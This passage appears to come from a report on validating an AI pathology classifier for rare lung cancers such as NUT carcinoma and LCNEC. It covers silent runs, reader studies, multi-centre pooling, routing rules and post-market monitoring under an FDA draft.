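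Out of every 10,000 patients, the classifier would correctly label about 46 as having LCNEC and wrongly label about 199. About four out of five LCNEC labels would therefore be wrong, so a pathologist would need to confirm each one with protein stains before an oncologist chose a treatment. The laboratory would do about five sets of stains for each LCNEC it confirmed, which may be acceptable if it already stains most of these tumours.

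### A silent run and a test with pathologists

Before going live, the hospital runs the classifier on its own slides for about three months without showing anyone the answers. This silent run can reveal practical problems, such as files the software cannot open, and it shows whether the workload matches the plan. Among 500 tumours, the classifier should give no answer for about 75, although random variation would usually put the number anywhere from 59 to 91. A much higher number would suggest that the hospital's slides differ from the test slides.

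During the silent run, pathologists make their diagnoses without seeing the classifier's answers, so the hospital can compare the two fairly. But 500 tumours would include only about three large-cell neuroendocrine carcinomas (LCNECs), so the silent run can't replace the enriched set.

A silent run also cannot show how the classifier's answers affect pathologists. For that, the hospital or developer needs a reader study in which pathologists diagnose the same cases with and without the classifier. According to the FDA draft, such studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps doctors read medical images. The cases should include NUT carcinomas that the classifier labels as small cell carcinoma with high confidence. The error may do little harm if pathologists still order the right stain. But if they order it less often with the classifier than without it, the "no answer" threshold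 or the display needs to change.

Before the system goes live, the hospital also needs a way to store each input, the classifier's answer and the final diagnosis, as Bakumenko and colleagues recommend. Without these records, nobody could later calculate a miss rate for a rare type or run the drift tests described earlier.

### When a type has too few cases

**Developers should pool cases from many centres.** They do not always need to move patients' slides, because they can send the same frozen version of the software to each centre, run it there and collect only the results. Under this plan's pass mark, 17 NUT carcinomas would be enough if the software gave no confident wrong answers. Every centre would have to confirm its diagnoses in the same way, and the developer would have to report every centre's results, including poor ones.

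The FDA draft notes that poor performance in a subgroup may narrow the patients for whom a device is intended. But an exclusion on the label cannot keep NUT carcinomas away from the classifier, because nobody knows that a tumour is a NUT carcinoma when its slide is scanned. To send these cases to a person instead, the hospital needs a rule based on something it already knows at that point.

For example, the software could give no answer for patients under 40 who have never smoked, and a pathologist could order the NUT stain for them. Few lung cancer patients fit that description, so the extra work would be small. The rule would miss NUT carcinomas in older patients and smokers, but the hospital could reduce that risk by requiring protein stains before anyone accepts a "small cell carcinoma" answer. A warning in the manual would be weaker protection. The FDA acknowledges in its draft that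 telling users about a significant risk may not be enough to control it.

A regulator could approve the classifier on condition that its maker collects rare cases after release. The conditions should state who will collect the cases, when the maker will report the results, and how many errors would lead to a restriction. This plan is most suitable when a pathologist still reads every slide, because that gives patients some protection while the evidence is incomplete.

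According to the FDA draft, the agency generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an existing one, as nearly all AI devices have. But Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that, for devices based on generative AI, the FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards.

This exchange could work badly for rare cancers. A hospital may not see its first case of NUT carcinoma for years, and by then the maker may have replaced the software several times. Follow-up should therefore include many hospitals, and the maker should test each new version on the stored slides.

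### Whether these tests would delay useful tools

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It was writing about generative AI, but the concern also applies to slide classifiers. If a classifier would correct the diagnosis of one in every 100 patients with lung cancer, a one-year delay to collect more rare tumours would leave 20 diagnoses uncorrected at this hospital, mostly in patients with common cancers. Small companies might also be unable to pay for an enriched set.

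The plan avoids much of this delay because it doesn't require evidence on every type before release. The hospital could start using the classifier for the five labelled types once it had passed testing on them, with rules that send likely NUT carcinomas to a pathologist. An independent body could also spread the cost by testing many companies' products on one enriched set. It would need to keep the slides secret and occasionally replace them so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test.

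A hospital with few pathologists could reasonably accept a less demanding test on rare cancers. If patients would otherwise wait months for a diagnosis or never receive one, a classifier that misnames some rare cancers may still do more good than harm. Sending slides to a pathologist also works only if one is available to read them. The hospital would still need to measure how often the classifier is confidently wrong, because it would have fewer chances to correct those errors.
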